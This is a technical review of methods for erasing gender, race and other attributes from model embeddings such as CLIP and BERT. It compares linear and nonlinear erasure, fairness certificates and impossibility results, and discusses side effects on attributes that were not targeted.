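| 0 (no edit) | 95.9% | 55.6% | 71.0% | 18.8 |
| 0.6 (recommended) | 95.2% | 56.2% | 70.8% | 14.2 |
| 1 | 92.7% | 51.4% | 62.6% | 10.6 |

At the recommended weight, gender skew falls by about a quarter, but gender is almost as easy to predict as before and age is slightly easier to predict. An and colleagues describe these results as a reduction in "linear bias", so they presumably used a linear classifier to predict these attributes. A nonlinear one might recover more information about them.

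An edit can reduce skew in search results while leaving gender detectable, because shrinking a difference between groups affects a search more than a classifier. Suppose men average 1 and women −1 along some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If an edit scales all values along that direction to 40%, the averages become 0.4 and −0.4 and the standard deviation becomes 0.2. The groups overlap as much as before, so a classifier can make the same predictions by multiplying its weight for that direction by 2.5. But in a search, the direction contributes less than half as much to each photograph's similarity to the query, so other features have more influence on the ranking.

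The equal-averages result implies that a linear predictor can beat a constant guess whenever the groups' average embeddings differ, however many sets of latents produced them. It therefore also exposes a gap in the argument by An and colleagues that rebuilding photographs from different sets of latents leaves no single direction that separates the groups. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the rebuilt averages should stay fairly close to the original ones, apart from what the switched-off latents contributed. An and colleagues acknowledge that signals of bias may persist, spread over different latents in different photographs.

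Applying LEACE to the final embeddings would make the group averages equal on the labelled photographs, but its effect on search results would need separate testing.

### Does training remove more?

Some trained methods, such as SANER and the learned prompts, change only text embeddings, so a classifier can read gender from the image embeddings just as well as before. The same is true of feature edits that change only text, such as SEM.

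Adversarial training aims to make an attribute unreadable, but a new classifier may still detect it when the adversary cannot. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that adversarial methods fail to remove all information about a protected attribute from text representations.

Newer methods have the same problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several on BERT after fine-tuning it for a task. They used the biographies and two sets of tweets, in which the "race" label comes from the tweet's dialect, and then trained nonlinear classifiers to recover the attribute. Two of the methods tested, AdS and FaRM, also fine-tune the encoder to remove the attribute.

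Even after the most effective existing method was applied, these classifiers were right 12 to 14 percentage points more often than someone who always guesses the larger group. For gender in the biographies, they were right about 68% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the larger group. With BERT's weights unchanged and no task labels, the gaps were 8 to 12 points.

### Measuring nonlinear dependence

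Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding, unless the method's users know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, an embedding could contain gender in encrypted form, so nobody could find and erase it.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, assumes that the dependence is smoother than that. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between smooth functions of the embedding and functions of the attribute. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are statistically independent, in which case no classifier of any kind can do better than guessing. For a sample of n people, the estimate is

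HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K contains the similarity of every pair of embeddings, and L contains the similarity of every pair of labels. H, the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry, removes the averages. HSIC is high when pairs with similar labels tend to have similar embeddings.

In the four-point example, let the similarity of two embeddings at distance d be exp(−d²/4), and let the similarity of two labels be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. HSIC is then about 0.05, even though neither coordinate covaries with the group. If the embedding similarity is instead the dot product, HSIC is 0, because the dot product detects only linear patterns.

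Obliviator trains a small network to produce new embeddings that have a low HSIC with the protected attribute and a high HSIC with the original embeddings and, if available, the task labels. It then computes features of the new embeddings that preserve as much of the wanted information as possible but have no covariance with the attribute. It repeats both steps many times. Because it trains a network, Obliviator is a training-based method, even though the language model's own weights can stay fixed.

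### The price of nonlinear removal

Obliviator reduced the accuracy of the attacks run by Akbari and colleagues to about chance on all three datasets, but the loss of task accuracy varied widely. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, reducing the accuracy of race predictions to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, the same removal lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

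*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) found that using Obliviator to remove gender from the biographies also made profession much harder to predict. Classifiers trained on the original BERT embeddings predicted profession with about 80% accuracy. After Obliviator had reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, profession accuracy was also about 56%, or 61% if Obliviator had used the profession labels. On embeddings from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger and newer model, profession accuracy was about 70% when Obliviator used those labels. Simai and colleagues were comparing Obliviator with their own method, but Akbari and colleagues also found that removal sacrifices less useful information on more capable language models.

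The last traces of an attribute take the longest to remove. With BERT's weights unchanged and no profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce the accuracy of gender prediction on the biographies from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance.

A failed attack can also make erasure look successful when it isn't. Akbari and colleagues tried a simpler version of Obliviator that trains one larger network in a single step. Neural networks trained to recover gender from its output did no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers compressed the embeddings, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The original embeddings had therefore still contained information about gender, in a form that those networks struggled to learn. Because of this,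 the researchers based their main results on the highest accuracy from ten attacks of both kinds.

An attacker who knows the edit may also be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues showed this with toxicity in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They tested edits including MiMiC, which moves the embeddings of toxic prompts so that their average and covariance match those of harmless ones. A new classifier could then distinguish the two kinds with 71.3% accuracy. After the edit was reversed, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited embeddings. A projection is safer in this respect because it deletes a direction and cannot be reversed from its output alone.

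### A proof that assumes the attribute is gone

The method that Simai and colleagues propose is an autoencoder that receives gender separately. Its encoder turns an embedding x into a code z of 512 numbers. Its decoder d then rebuilds x from z and the person's gender c, so the code doesn't need to contain gender. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − d(z, c)‖²

plus λ × HSIC(z, c), where λ sets the strength of the removal. It requires gender labels but no task labels.

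The researchers call the result "perfectly nonlinearly guarded" if the code is statistically independent of the attribute and no other independent code computed from x retains more information about x. They prove that this holds under four conditions:

- The embedding is a one-to-one function of the attribute and a hidden variable U, which stands for everything else.
- U is statistically independent of the attribute.
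- The decoder rebuilds every embedding perfectly.
- The code is statistically independent of the attribute in the whole population, and not only in the training data.

The last condition already says that the attribute is gone. What the theorem adds is that nothing else has been lost. If the code is independent of the attribute, the information it carries about the embedding equals

H(X|C) − H(X|Z, C)

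where H(X|C) is the uncertainty about the embedding that remains once one knows the attribute, and H(X|Z, C) is what remains once one also knows the code. Perfect rebuilding makes the second term zero, so no other independent code can carry more. This is a guarantee about what the method preserves. Whether training actually removes the attribute is a matter for measurement, and Simai and colleagues say that they do not prove that training reaches the ideal conditions.

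The other conditions are also hard to meet. U includes a person's profession, which is associated with gender in the biographies, so U can't be independent of gender there. The theorem also treats all quantities as discrete, whereas embeddings are continuous.

The results are still the best of any method in these tests. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, a nonlinear classifier recovered gender 54.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the larger group, and accuracy at predicting profession was 72.3%. For each method, the researchers reported the best of five training runs, so a typical run may do somewhat worse. Other kinds of classifier recovered gender at most 56.8% of the time. On one set of tweets, a classifier that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours predicted race correctly 57.3% of the time, about seven points above chance.

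Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly on the tweets. They computed HSIC between the codes and the labels, shuffled the labels 500 times, and checked whether the original HSIC was unusually high compared with its values for the shuffled labels. If the codes were independent of race, about one test in 20 would wrongly find a dependence. With samples of 1,000 tweets, none of the 20 tests on either dataset found one. With samples of 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 tests did on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. A weak dependence therefore remains, and an attacker with enough data could detect it.

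All of these nonlinear tests use text embeddings from language models with at most seven billion parameters, and none uses CLIP. If the method were applied to CLIP's photographs, the new codes couldn't be compared with CLIP's text embeddings. A developer could return the photographs to CLIP's original space by decoding each one's code with the same gender value. The result would depend only on the code, so it could contain no more information about gender than the code does, but any decoding errors could make the search less accurate.

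## If the attribute is gone, are later decisions fair?

If an edit removes gender from embeddings so completely that women and men have exactly the same distribution of embeddings, any classifier that uses only these embeddings will answer "yes" for the same share of women as of men, because it receives the same mix of inputs from both groups. This property is called demographic parity.

If the features still contain some information about gender, a version of the limit on linear yes-or-no classifiers applies to yes-or-no classifiers of every kind. A classifier's "yes" rates for women and men can differ by at most 2B − 1, where B is the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on women and on men) that any classifier reaches at identifying gender from those features.

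This limit applies only to the population in which B was measured. Demographic parity is also a narrow idea of fairness, since an employer could satisfy it by hiring the best-qualified men and an equal share of women chosen at random. Equalized odds is a stricter criterion that requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

### When the population changes

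*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity in every population. Under its definition, a representation is fair only if every classifier that uses it is fair, including one built to discriminate.

Suppose an embedding records only whether a job applicant has worked abroad, and half of the women and half of the men have. The embedding then contains no information about gender, and a classifier that shortlists everyone who has worked abroad picks half of each group. If another employer uses the same classifier, but all the women who apply there have worked abroad and none of the men have, it shortlists all of the women and none of the men.

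The proof uses the same idea. If a classifier gives people different answers, one can imagine a population made up only of women who get one answer and men who get the other. Real populations rarely change this much, but smaller changes also matter. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men had worked abroad, the gap would be 20 points.

Demographic parity fails when the people within a group change, for instance if a bank branch attracts richer members of one group. A change in group sizes alone doesn't break it, because the share accepted within each group stays the same. This makes one of Lechner and colleagues' examples misleading. It compares a branch that has 80 loan applicants from one group and 37 from the other with the designer's data, which had 10,000 and 20,000.

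### Two tasks in the same population

Equalized odds can fail even if the population stays the same. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks that share one representation, such as finding qualified nurses and finding qualified pilots. They prove that no representation can both allow a perfectly accurate classifier for each task and ensure that every classifier built on it has equal error rates for women and men on both tasks. The result doesn't apply if women and men are equally likely to be qualified for each job, or if the two tasks have identical or exactly opposite labels.

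For example, suppose that half of the women and half of the men are qualified as pilots, while 60% of the women and 20% of the men are qualified as nurses. The representation allows a perfect nurse classifier, which someone could use to choose pilots. If its error rates for qualified and unqualified pilots were the same for women and men, it would accept the same share of each group, because half of each group is qualified as pilots. But it accepts 60% of the women and 20% of the men, so its error rates must differ.

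Someone who wanted good pilots would not choose them this way, so the theorem matters most when a representation has to protect people from users who want to discriminate. A perfectly accurate pilot classifier satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors. The theorem does not establish how unequal the error rates of an ordinary, imperfect pilot classifier would be.

### What is possible without a change of population

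Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, obtained a more positive result in the same year. They describe it as a complement to the impossibility results, because they assume that the population doesn't change. Their guarantee uses two numbers between 0 and 1:

- α = 2B − 1, where B is again the best balanced accuracy at predicting the protected attribute.
- β = 2(1 − T), where T is the best balanced accuracy at predicting the task's correct answers.

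Both are zero in the ideal case. Shen and colleagues prove that seven measures of unfairness, including the gaps in "yes" rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, are each at most

C × max(α, β)

where C depends on the measure, the group sizes and the share of positive labels in each group. The designer doesn't need to know the task in advance. The guarantee is useful only if the representation predicts the task well, but Shen and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to deploy classifiers for tasks it predicts badly.

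This is compatible with the theorem about nurses and pilots because α and β can both be zero only if the groups have the same share of positive labels. Suppose the groups are equally large and 80% of men but only 20% of women have a positive label. If an embedding contains no information about gender, any classifier using it must predict a positive label for the same share of both groups. If that share is 50%, the classifier is wrong about at least 30% of each group. No other share gives a lower average error, so no classifier using the embedding can be more than 70% accurate.

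The guarantees can be too weak to help. In a test on census data, Shen and colleagues lowered the balanced accuracy of gender prediction from 84.6% to 57.3%. Their formula then guaranteed a gender gap of at most 14.6 points in the rate of "yes" answers for an income prediction, and the measured gap was 2.9. For true positive rates, the measured gap was 3.8 points, but the guaranteed limit was 100, the largest gap possible.

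The results were better for pictures of objects, with colour as the protected attribute, made independent of shape. For predictions of shape, the upper limit on the gap in true positive rates was 33.6 points, and the measured gap was 0.7. With photographs of faces, however, a support vector machine could still predict gender from the "gender-blind" embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 75.7%, so the rate at which it predicts a given gender differs by about 51 points between women and men.

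These limits also rely on an estimate of α from a trained neural network. If a stronger classifier could identify gender more often, the true limits would be higher.

### Removing an attribute overall or within each label

Equalized odds compares people who have the same correct answer, so one might try to remove gender separately within each group that shares a correct answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conflicts with removing gender overall. The paper is about privacy, specifically what medical embeddings reveal when a hospital shares them for one diagnosis, but the same mathematics applies to fairness.

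For linear classifiers, overall removal means the two groups have the same average embedding, which is the condition for linear guardedness. Removal within each label means the groups have the same average among people with a positive label, and also among people with a negative label. If the attribute and the task are associated, an embedding can meet both conditions only if it loses all linear information about the task.

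The proof takes a few lines. Consider any linear score computed from the embedding, and suppose the attribute is gone within each label. The average score is then g₁ for people with a positive label and g₀ for people with a negative one, whatever their group. If a share π of a group has a positive label, the group's average score is

g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀)

The difference between the averages of two groups is therefore

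(π₁ − π₂)(g₁ − g₀)

Removing the attribute overall requires either the association between the attribute and the task or the task signal to be zero, because the product of the two must be zero.

Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women have a positive label, so the association is 0.6. Let the average score be 1 for people with positive labels and 0 for people with negative ones, so the task signal is 1. Men then average 0.8 and women 0.2, a difference of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from every man's score would make the averages equal, but men would then score 0.6 lower on average than women with the same label.

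This subtraction also makes the task harder. Men with a positive label now score 0.4 on average, only slightly more than women with a negative label, who average 0. With equally large groups, the positive person is a man and the negative person is a woman in 64% of all pairs of one positive and one negative person. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each subgroup, the AUC for the task falls from 76% to 67%.

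A more powerful erasure method doesn't avoid the conflict. He and colleagues prove a similar result for embeddings that are completely independent of the attribute, so the result also covers nonlinear methods such as Obliviator. If the attribute and the task are associated, no score based on such an embedding can be both informative about the task and independent of the attribute within each label.

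Even when the attribute and the label are not associated, removing the attribute overall can leave it readable among people with the same label. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women have a positive label, and an embedding records only whether a person is a man with a positive label or a woman with a negative one. The embedding alone reveals nothing about gender, but anyone who also knows the label can work out the person's gender.

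### Testing a task-conditional eraser

TC-LEACE, from He and colleagues, removes the attribute within each label and leaves the difference that comes from the association between attribute and label. It uses LEACE's formula, but its projection covers the directions in which the whitened embeddings vary with the attribute among people with the same label. With two labels and two groups, there are at most two such directions.

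To fit the formula, a developer needs data in which each image has both a task label and an attribute label. The same edit then applies to every new image, which needs no labels. On the data used for fitting, every linear score has the same average in both groups within each task label. This is weaker than equalized odds, because groups with equal averages can still have different error rates at a given cut-off.

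He and colleagues tested the method on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the association was 0.77. In each split, they put all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data.

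The table gives AUC in percent for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest radiographs. Lower is better in the rows about tubes. Unless the row mentions a linear classifier, the tube results come from either a linear classifier or a neural network, whichever did better in validation.

| What a new classifier predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 90.7 | 73.1 | 86.5 |
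| Pneumothorax, neural network | 91.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 93.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 87.0 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear classifier | 82.2 | 60.6 | 62.4 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score on its medical task by 17.6 points, and TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of that loss. Among patients with the same diagnosis, tubes were about equally easy to detect after either edit. Neither edit prevents a nonlinear classifier from detecting tubes.

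The fourth row shows that the embedding still reveals information about tubes beyond the diagnosis after LEACE, because a classifier with no extra information would score 50% there. An auditor who looked only at the third row could miss this, because the embedding alone predicts tubes with an AUC of 80.4%, below the 88.6% possible from the diagnosis alone.

After LEACE, the linear classifier also became much worse at recognizing a pneumothorax in patients who had already been treated with a tube. Its AUC for distinguishing their images from those with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 94.9% to 61.4%. For patients with a pneumothorax but no tube, it fell from 88.6% to 80.8%. He and colleagues suggest that erasing race or sex from medical embeddings could similarly reduce accuracy wherever a disease is more common in one group, although they did not test this.

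Only 170 images had a tube but no pneumothorax, so the estimate of the direction to remove for that label is imprecise. Two other encoders, BiomedCLIP and DINOv2, gave a similar overall pattern, though tubes were about two points easier to detect within a diagnosis after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

For a broader test, He and colleagues used 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and treated one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the protected attribute. The association between the two ranged from 0 to 0.68. They tested CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE encoders. After LEACE, classifiers given the task label could still predict the protected attribute with an average AUC of 86% to 90%, depending on the encoder.

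TC-LEACE helped mainly when the association was strong. The researchers measured the part of the task loss that comes from comparing people in different groups. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, this loss was 3.1 to 3.9 points for linear classifiers under LEACE, and TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of it. In the third with the weakest associations, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

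A developer can estimate this loss in advance from the unedited embeddings alone. On CelebA, the estimates were off by about 0.3 points on average.

### What training can promise for one task

TC-LEACE edits features, but it needs the task labels, and a developer who has those can also train a classifier for the task directly. The developer chooses a definition of fairness that suits the task and adds it as a constraint, for example that true positive rates for women and men may differ by at most five percentage points. This doesn't require hiding gender, so the conflict between the two kinds of removal doesn't arise.

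The constraint applies to the training data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) warned to expect slight violations on new data from the same source, and proposed enforcing constraints on a separate validation set. According to *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), even enforcing them on a validation set did not make large networks fair on test data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found the largest gaps between training and test fairness when training data were scarce.

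A developer can get a statistical guarantee by testing the finished classifier on people whose data was not used to build it. Suppose it returns "yes" for 30% of 1,000 women and 27% of 1,000 men. The measured gap is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7. The developer can then state with 95% confidence that the gap is at most about 7 points in the population they were sampled from. The calculation is the same whether the developer edited features or retrained the model.

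Such a result is weak evidence about other tasks that use the same representation. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that a representation containing only the yes-or-no answer to one task will look as good as a much richer representation if researchers judge both on that task alone. They tested existing methods on four further tasks for each of two datasets, one from a census and one about health. Performance got worse on tasks that had little to do with the original one, and some "fair" representations led to less fair classifiers than ordinary training did.

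### Certificates for every classifier

Some training-based methods provide a certificate that covers every later classifier in the same population, whatever its task. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) does this by limiting the number of possible representations. It trains a decision tree to separate people by the task label while keeping the groups mixed, and gives everyone in the same leaf the same representation.

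Suppose a tree has three leaves, which contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the women and 40%, 30% and 30% of the men. A classifier must treat everyone in a leaf alike, so the most unfair one accepts only the people in the first leaf. It accepts 50% of the women and 40% of the men, a gap of 10 points. FARE estimates these shares from samples and adds a margin for sampling error, which gives a limit on the gap that holds with 95% confidence. The samples must be independent and come from the population in which people will use the representation, and those used to estimate the mix of groups in each leaf must not have been used to train the tree.

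In a test on health records with age as the protected attribute, one classifier had a measured gap of 26.2 points, below the certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all their gaps stayed below the limit. The limits were looser when the representations were used for five other predictions, ranging from 48 to 73 points while the measured gaps were at most 20.

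FARE's experiments used tables of data about people, not images. A developer could sort CLIP embeddings into a limited number of clusters and compute the same kind of certificate, but a search engine could then no longer rank the photographs within a cluster, because they would all have the same representation.

FRG, a later method, works with continuous embeddings and lets the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, describe three steps:

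1. Train a representation on one part of the data, with a penalty for the gap that an adversary can produce.
2. Train a new adversary to predict the protected attribute from the finished representation.
3. Measure that adversary's gap on data held back from both earlier steps. If the upper confidence limit is below the user's threshold, release the representation. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

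The method stops after a failure, because repeated attempts on the same held-back data would eventually pass by luck. The researchers allowed a 10% risk of exceeding the threshold and repeated each experiment with 20 training sets. The gap stayed within the threshold in at least 90% of runs, and the method returned a representation in at least 90%. Several competing methods met the threshold on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE also stayed within the thresholds, but its certified limits were often several times larger.

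The proof behind FRG assumes independent samples, estimates that follow a bell curve, and an adversary that produces the largest possible gap. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Neural networks, for example, missed gender information that was still present in the output of the simplified Obliviator. If FRG's adversary failed in the same way, the method would certify a representation that another classifier could exploit. FARE doesn't have this problem because it limits the number of representations, so the most unfair classifier can be calculated directly.

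FRG's final test doesn't depend on how the representation was made, so a developer could also apply it to an edited CLIP embedding. An embedding edited with DeBiasLens would fail at any useful threshold, because gender remains easy to predict at the method's recommended mixing weight. If half of the photographs show women, a linear gender classifier would answer "woman" about 90 percentage points more often for photographs of women than for photographs of men.

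Neither certificate covers a change in the population. Other guarantees do, but only if someone can say in advance how much the population will change. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a method by Giguere and colleagues for a single trained classifier. It needs the new population's demographic proportions, or at least a range for each, and returns no model if it can't establish fairness with enough confidence. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives a limit on how unfair a classifier can become when the new population differs from the old one by no more than a known amount. Lechner and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out such guarantees, because it assumes no limit on how much the new population can differ.

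## What happens with attributes and data the method was not built for?

A developer tests one version of a debiased model on chosen attributes and photographs. After release, people may care about an attribute that nobody targeted or about a combination of attributes. They may also search a different kind of photograph or fine-tune the model for a new purpose.

### Attributes nobody targeted

In DeBiasLens, An and colleagues switched off the latents for one attribute and measured skew on the others, which directly tests for side effects. The table gives race MaxSkew (multiplied by 100) for the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16.

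| Latents switched off | Mixing weight 0.6 | Mixing weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.0 | 57.6 |
| Gender | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| Age | 59.1 | 63.0 |
| Race | 55.8 | 43.5 |

Switching off the gender latents hardly affects race skew. At the recommended weight, switching off the age latents leaves race skew 1.9 points lower than switching off random latents does, but at full weight it leaves race skew 5.4 points higher. Age skew is lowest at full weight, so a developer who cared only about age might choose that setting and would not notice the effect on race without measuring it.

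Side effects also occur in image generators. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) used the ITI-GEN method to reduce eight biases, one at a time, in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of 26 occupations. The biases included gender, age, ethnicity and clothing. The targeted bias fell in most cases, but biases on other attributes got worse in over 29% of cases. Some of these changes may be noise, because any two samples of generated pictures differ a little.

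The tool BiasConnect estimates how reducing one bias would affect another. To estimate what balancing ethnicity would do to gender, it generates pictures from prompts that name each ethnicity, pools them in equal numbers and checks whether the pool is closer to an even gender split than the original pictures were. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the second bias would get worse. In one example with athletes, the score was −0.40 because the pictures of South Asian athletes showed mostly men. Across occupations, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual effects of applying ITI-GEN.

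Shukla and colleagues also use these scores in an algorithm, InterMit, that decides which bias to reduce next. It left an average bias of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN, and took 2.38 steps instead of 3.15. But InterMit rewrote the prompts, and ITI-GEN struggles with more than three attributes at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing a better order.

### Why fixing one bias can strengthen another

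*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) had already reported this pattern in ordinary image classifiers. The paper examines shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In its UrbanCars pictures, 95% of city cars have a city background and 95% have a city object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars usually have a country background and an object such as a cow. Many methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut made the network rely more on another.

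*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how this can happen in a simple linear model. The model adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right answer, subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one, and answers correctly if the total is positive.

Suppose the car's shape has a strength of 3, the background 4 and the object 2. A city car on a country road next to a fire hydrant scores 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, so the model gets it right. If training removes the influence of the object, which had been partly offsetting the misleading background, the score becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the model gets the same picture wrong.

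The hardest pictures, in which both cues are misleading, improve from −3 to −1 but are still wrong. If training instead removes the influence of the background, the lowest possible score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the model gets every picture right even though it still uses the object.

Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy for individual groups. Predictions for a group go from right to wrong exactly when the removed cue had been helping that group and was at least as strong as the group's remaining margin. In 19,200 simulated comparisons, the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in accuracy 99.4% of the time. Deep networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the same pattern.

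The proof assumes that the shortcuts are independent of one another among examples with the same label, and that training removes a shortcut completely. Social attributes often violate the first assumption. In FairFace, for example, the ratio of women to men differs between age bands. The second assumption also matters, because when training edited half of the images, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

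The same arithmetic applies to a feature edit, since a dot product between two embeddings is also a sum of contributions. A developer should therefore check accuracy for every group after either kind of debiasing, because worst-group accuracy could improve while another group loses accuracy.

### Combinations of attributes

A search can be balanced on each attribute separately and still leave out whole groups. Suppose it returns 50 older men and 50 young women from a pool in which all four combinations of gender and age are equally common. Gender MaxSkew and age MaxSkew are both 0, but older women and young men are missing. MaxSkew over the four combinations is ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.69, the same as gender MaxSkew for a search that returns only men from a balanced pool.

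In their supplement, An and colleagues report "intersectional fairness" results for DeBiasLens, in which they switch off the latents for several attributes at once:

| Latents switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −8.0% | −5.6% | −1.3% |
| Age | −8.1% | −18.0% | −3.1% |
| Race | −7.9% | −6.3% | −6.4% |
| Gender and age | −11.3% | −18.7% | −4.1% |
| Gender and race | −10.7% | −7.4% | −6.4% |
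| Age and race | −11.2% | −19.5% | −11.7% |
| All three | −11.4% | −19.5% | −12.0% |

The edits combine well. Race skew falls by 6.4% with only the race latents turned off and by 11.7% with the age latents turned off too. Turning off the age latents doesn't worsen race skew in this table, probably because the results use the recommended mixing weight of 0.6. The weight isn't given, but the table's age figures match the age skews measured at 0.6.

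Each column measures one attribute, so these results don't show whether combinations of attributes are treated fairly. A search that returned only older men and young women, in equal numbers, would look perfect on both gender and age. An and colleagues acknowledge that complex intersectional biases may need a different kind of autoencoder.

Lian and colleagues directly measured bias across combinations of attributes. On COCO, their method lowered MaxSkew over four groups defined by gender and skin tone from 13.4 to 10.1, while plain projection gave 13.6. The improvement on CelebA was smaller. There they measured the largest gap in true positive rates between any two of four gender and age groups, averaged over blond and non-blond hair. It fell from 25.1 to 23.6 points, so about 94% of it remained.

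For combinations of attributes, the method uses prompts for each group, such as older women, and reduces the differences between the prompts' embeddings. Four groups differ along at most three directions. FairFace's two genders, seven races and nine age bands make 126 groups, which could differ along as many as 125 directions. ViT-L/14 embeddings have only 768 dimensions, so an edit for all these groups could remove much more of the embedding than an edit for gender alone.

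Bias also gets harder to measure. The FairFace test set has 10,954 photographs, or about 87 per combination on average, and a balanced top 1,000 would include only about eight from each, so MaxSkew over all 126 combinations would depend heavily on chance.

### What it takes to add an attribute

Feature edits usually need less work than training when a developer wants to cover a new attribute:

| Method | What a new attribute requires |
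|---|---|
| Plain projection, Lian and colleagues' method | Prompts that name each group |
| SEM with bias descriptions | Sentences about each group |
| DeBiasLens | Labelled examples of each group, to pick latents |
| S&P TopK | Labelled photographs and a new direction |
| SANER | Word lists and another training run |
| Learned prompt, DeAR | Labelled photographs and another training run |

DeBiasLens's advantage depends on whether its autoencoder has already learned a suitable latent for the attribute. An autoencoder trained on cropped faces may have no latent for a wheelchair or for religious clothing. An and colleagues tested only age and gender on their synthetic images, partly because religion, disability and socio-economic status seemed to show more in backgrounds and clothing. They also warn that FairFace may not capture subtle or culturally specific biases.

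S&P TopK combines latents into one direction, using a step that Bărbălau and colleagues designed for attributes with two groups. An attribute such as race, which has seven groups in FairFace, has no single direction like "male minus female". Bărbălau and colleagues also say that their work doesn't address the risk of strengthening other biases.

Retraining can take less initial compute than feature editing. For assistants, An and colleagues report 1.42 GPU-hours for DeBiasLens and 0.32 for LoRA. If every attribute needed its own LoRA run, DeBiasLens's autoencoder would take less total compute from the fifth attribute on. But one LoRA run can cover several attributes if the training data include them all.

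### Methods that need no named attribute

Some biases are hard to anticipate. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cardboard boxes have a Chinese watermark, and that networks had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a box. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP had a milder form of the same weakness, and its accuracy on pictures of boxes was 12 to 16 percentage points higher when the pictures had the watermark.

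A few methods try to reduce bias without being told what it is. SEM-i relies on paraphrases of the query, while RoboShot, an earlier method, asks a language model which concepts might mislead CLIP and removes them. Guimard and colleagues compared their worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Method | CelebA, ViT-B/16 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
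| Unedited CLIP | 61.2 | 78.0 | 25.0 | 39.6 |
| RoboShot | 69.3 | 81.2 | 26.2 | 48.5 |
| SEM-i | 61.0 | 74.4 | 49.6 | 52.3 |

SEM-i helps a lot with backgrounds on Waterbirds but not with gender on CelebA, where it lowers worst-group accuracy on the larger model. RoboShot improves results on both datasets with both models, but it increases gender bias when FairFace is searched with stereotype queries, raising MaxSkew from 0.346 to 0.508 on ViT-B/16.

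Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, propose two methods that edit image embeddings. DIAL needs the names of the unwanted features, such as "male" and "female", but no labelled images. It works in three steps:

1. Let CLIP classify the images, and pick out those that look out of place in their predicted class because they lie far from its average embedding or because their nearest neighbours mostly belong to another class.
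2. Find latents whose decoder direction resembles the text embedding of an unwanted feature and that are more active in images that CLIP matches to this feature.
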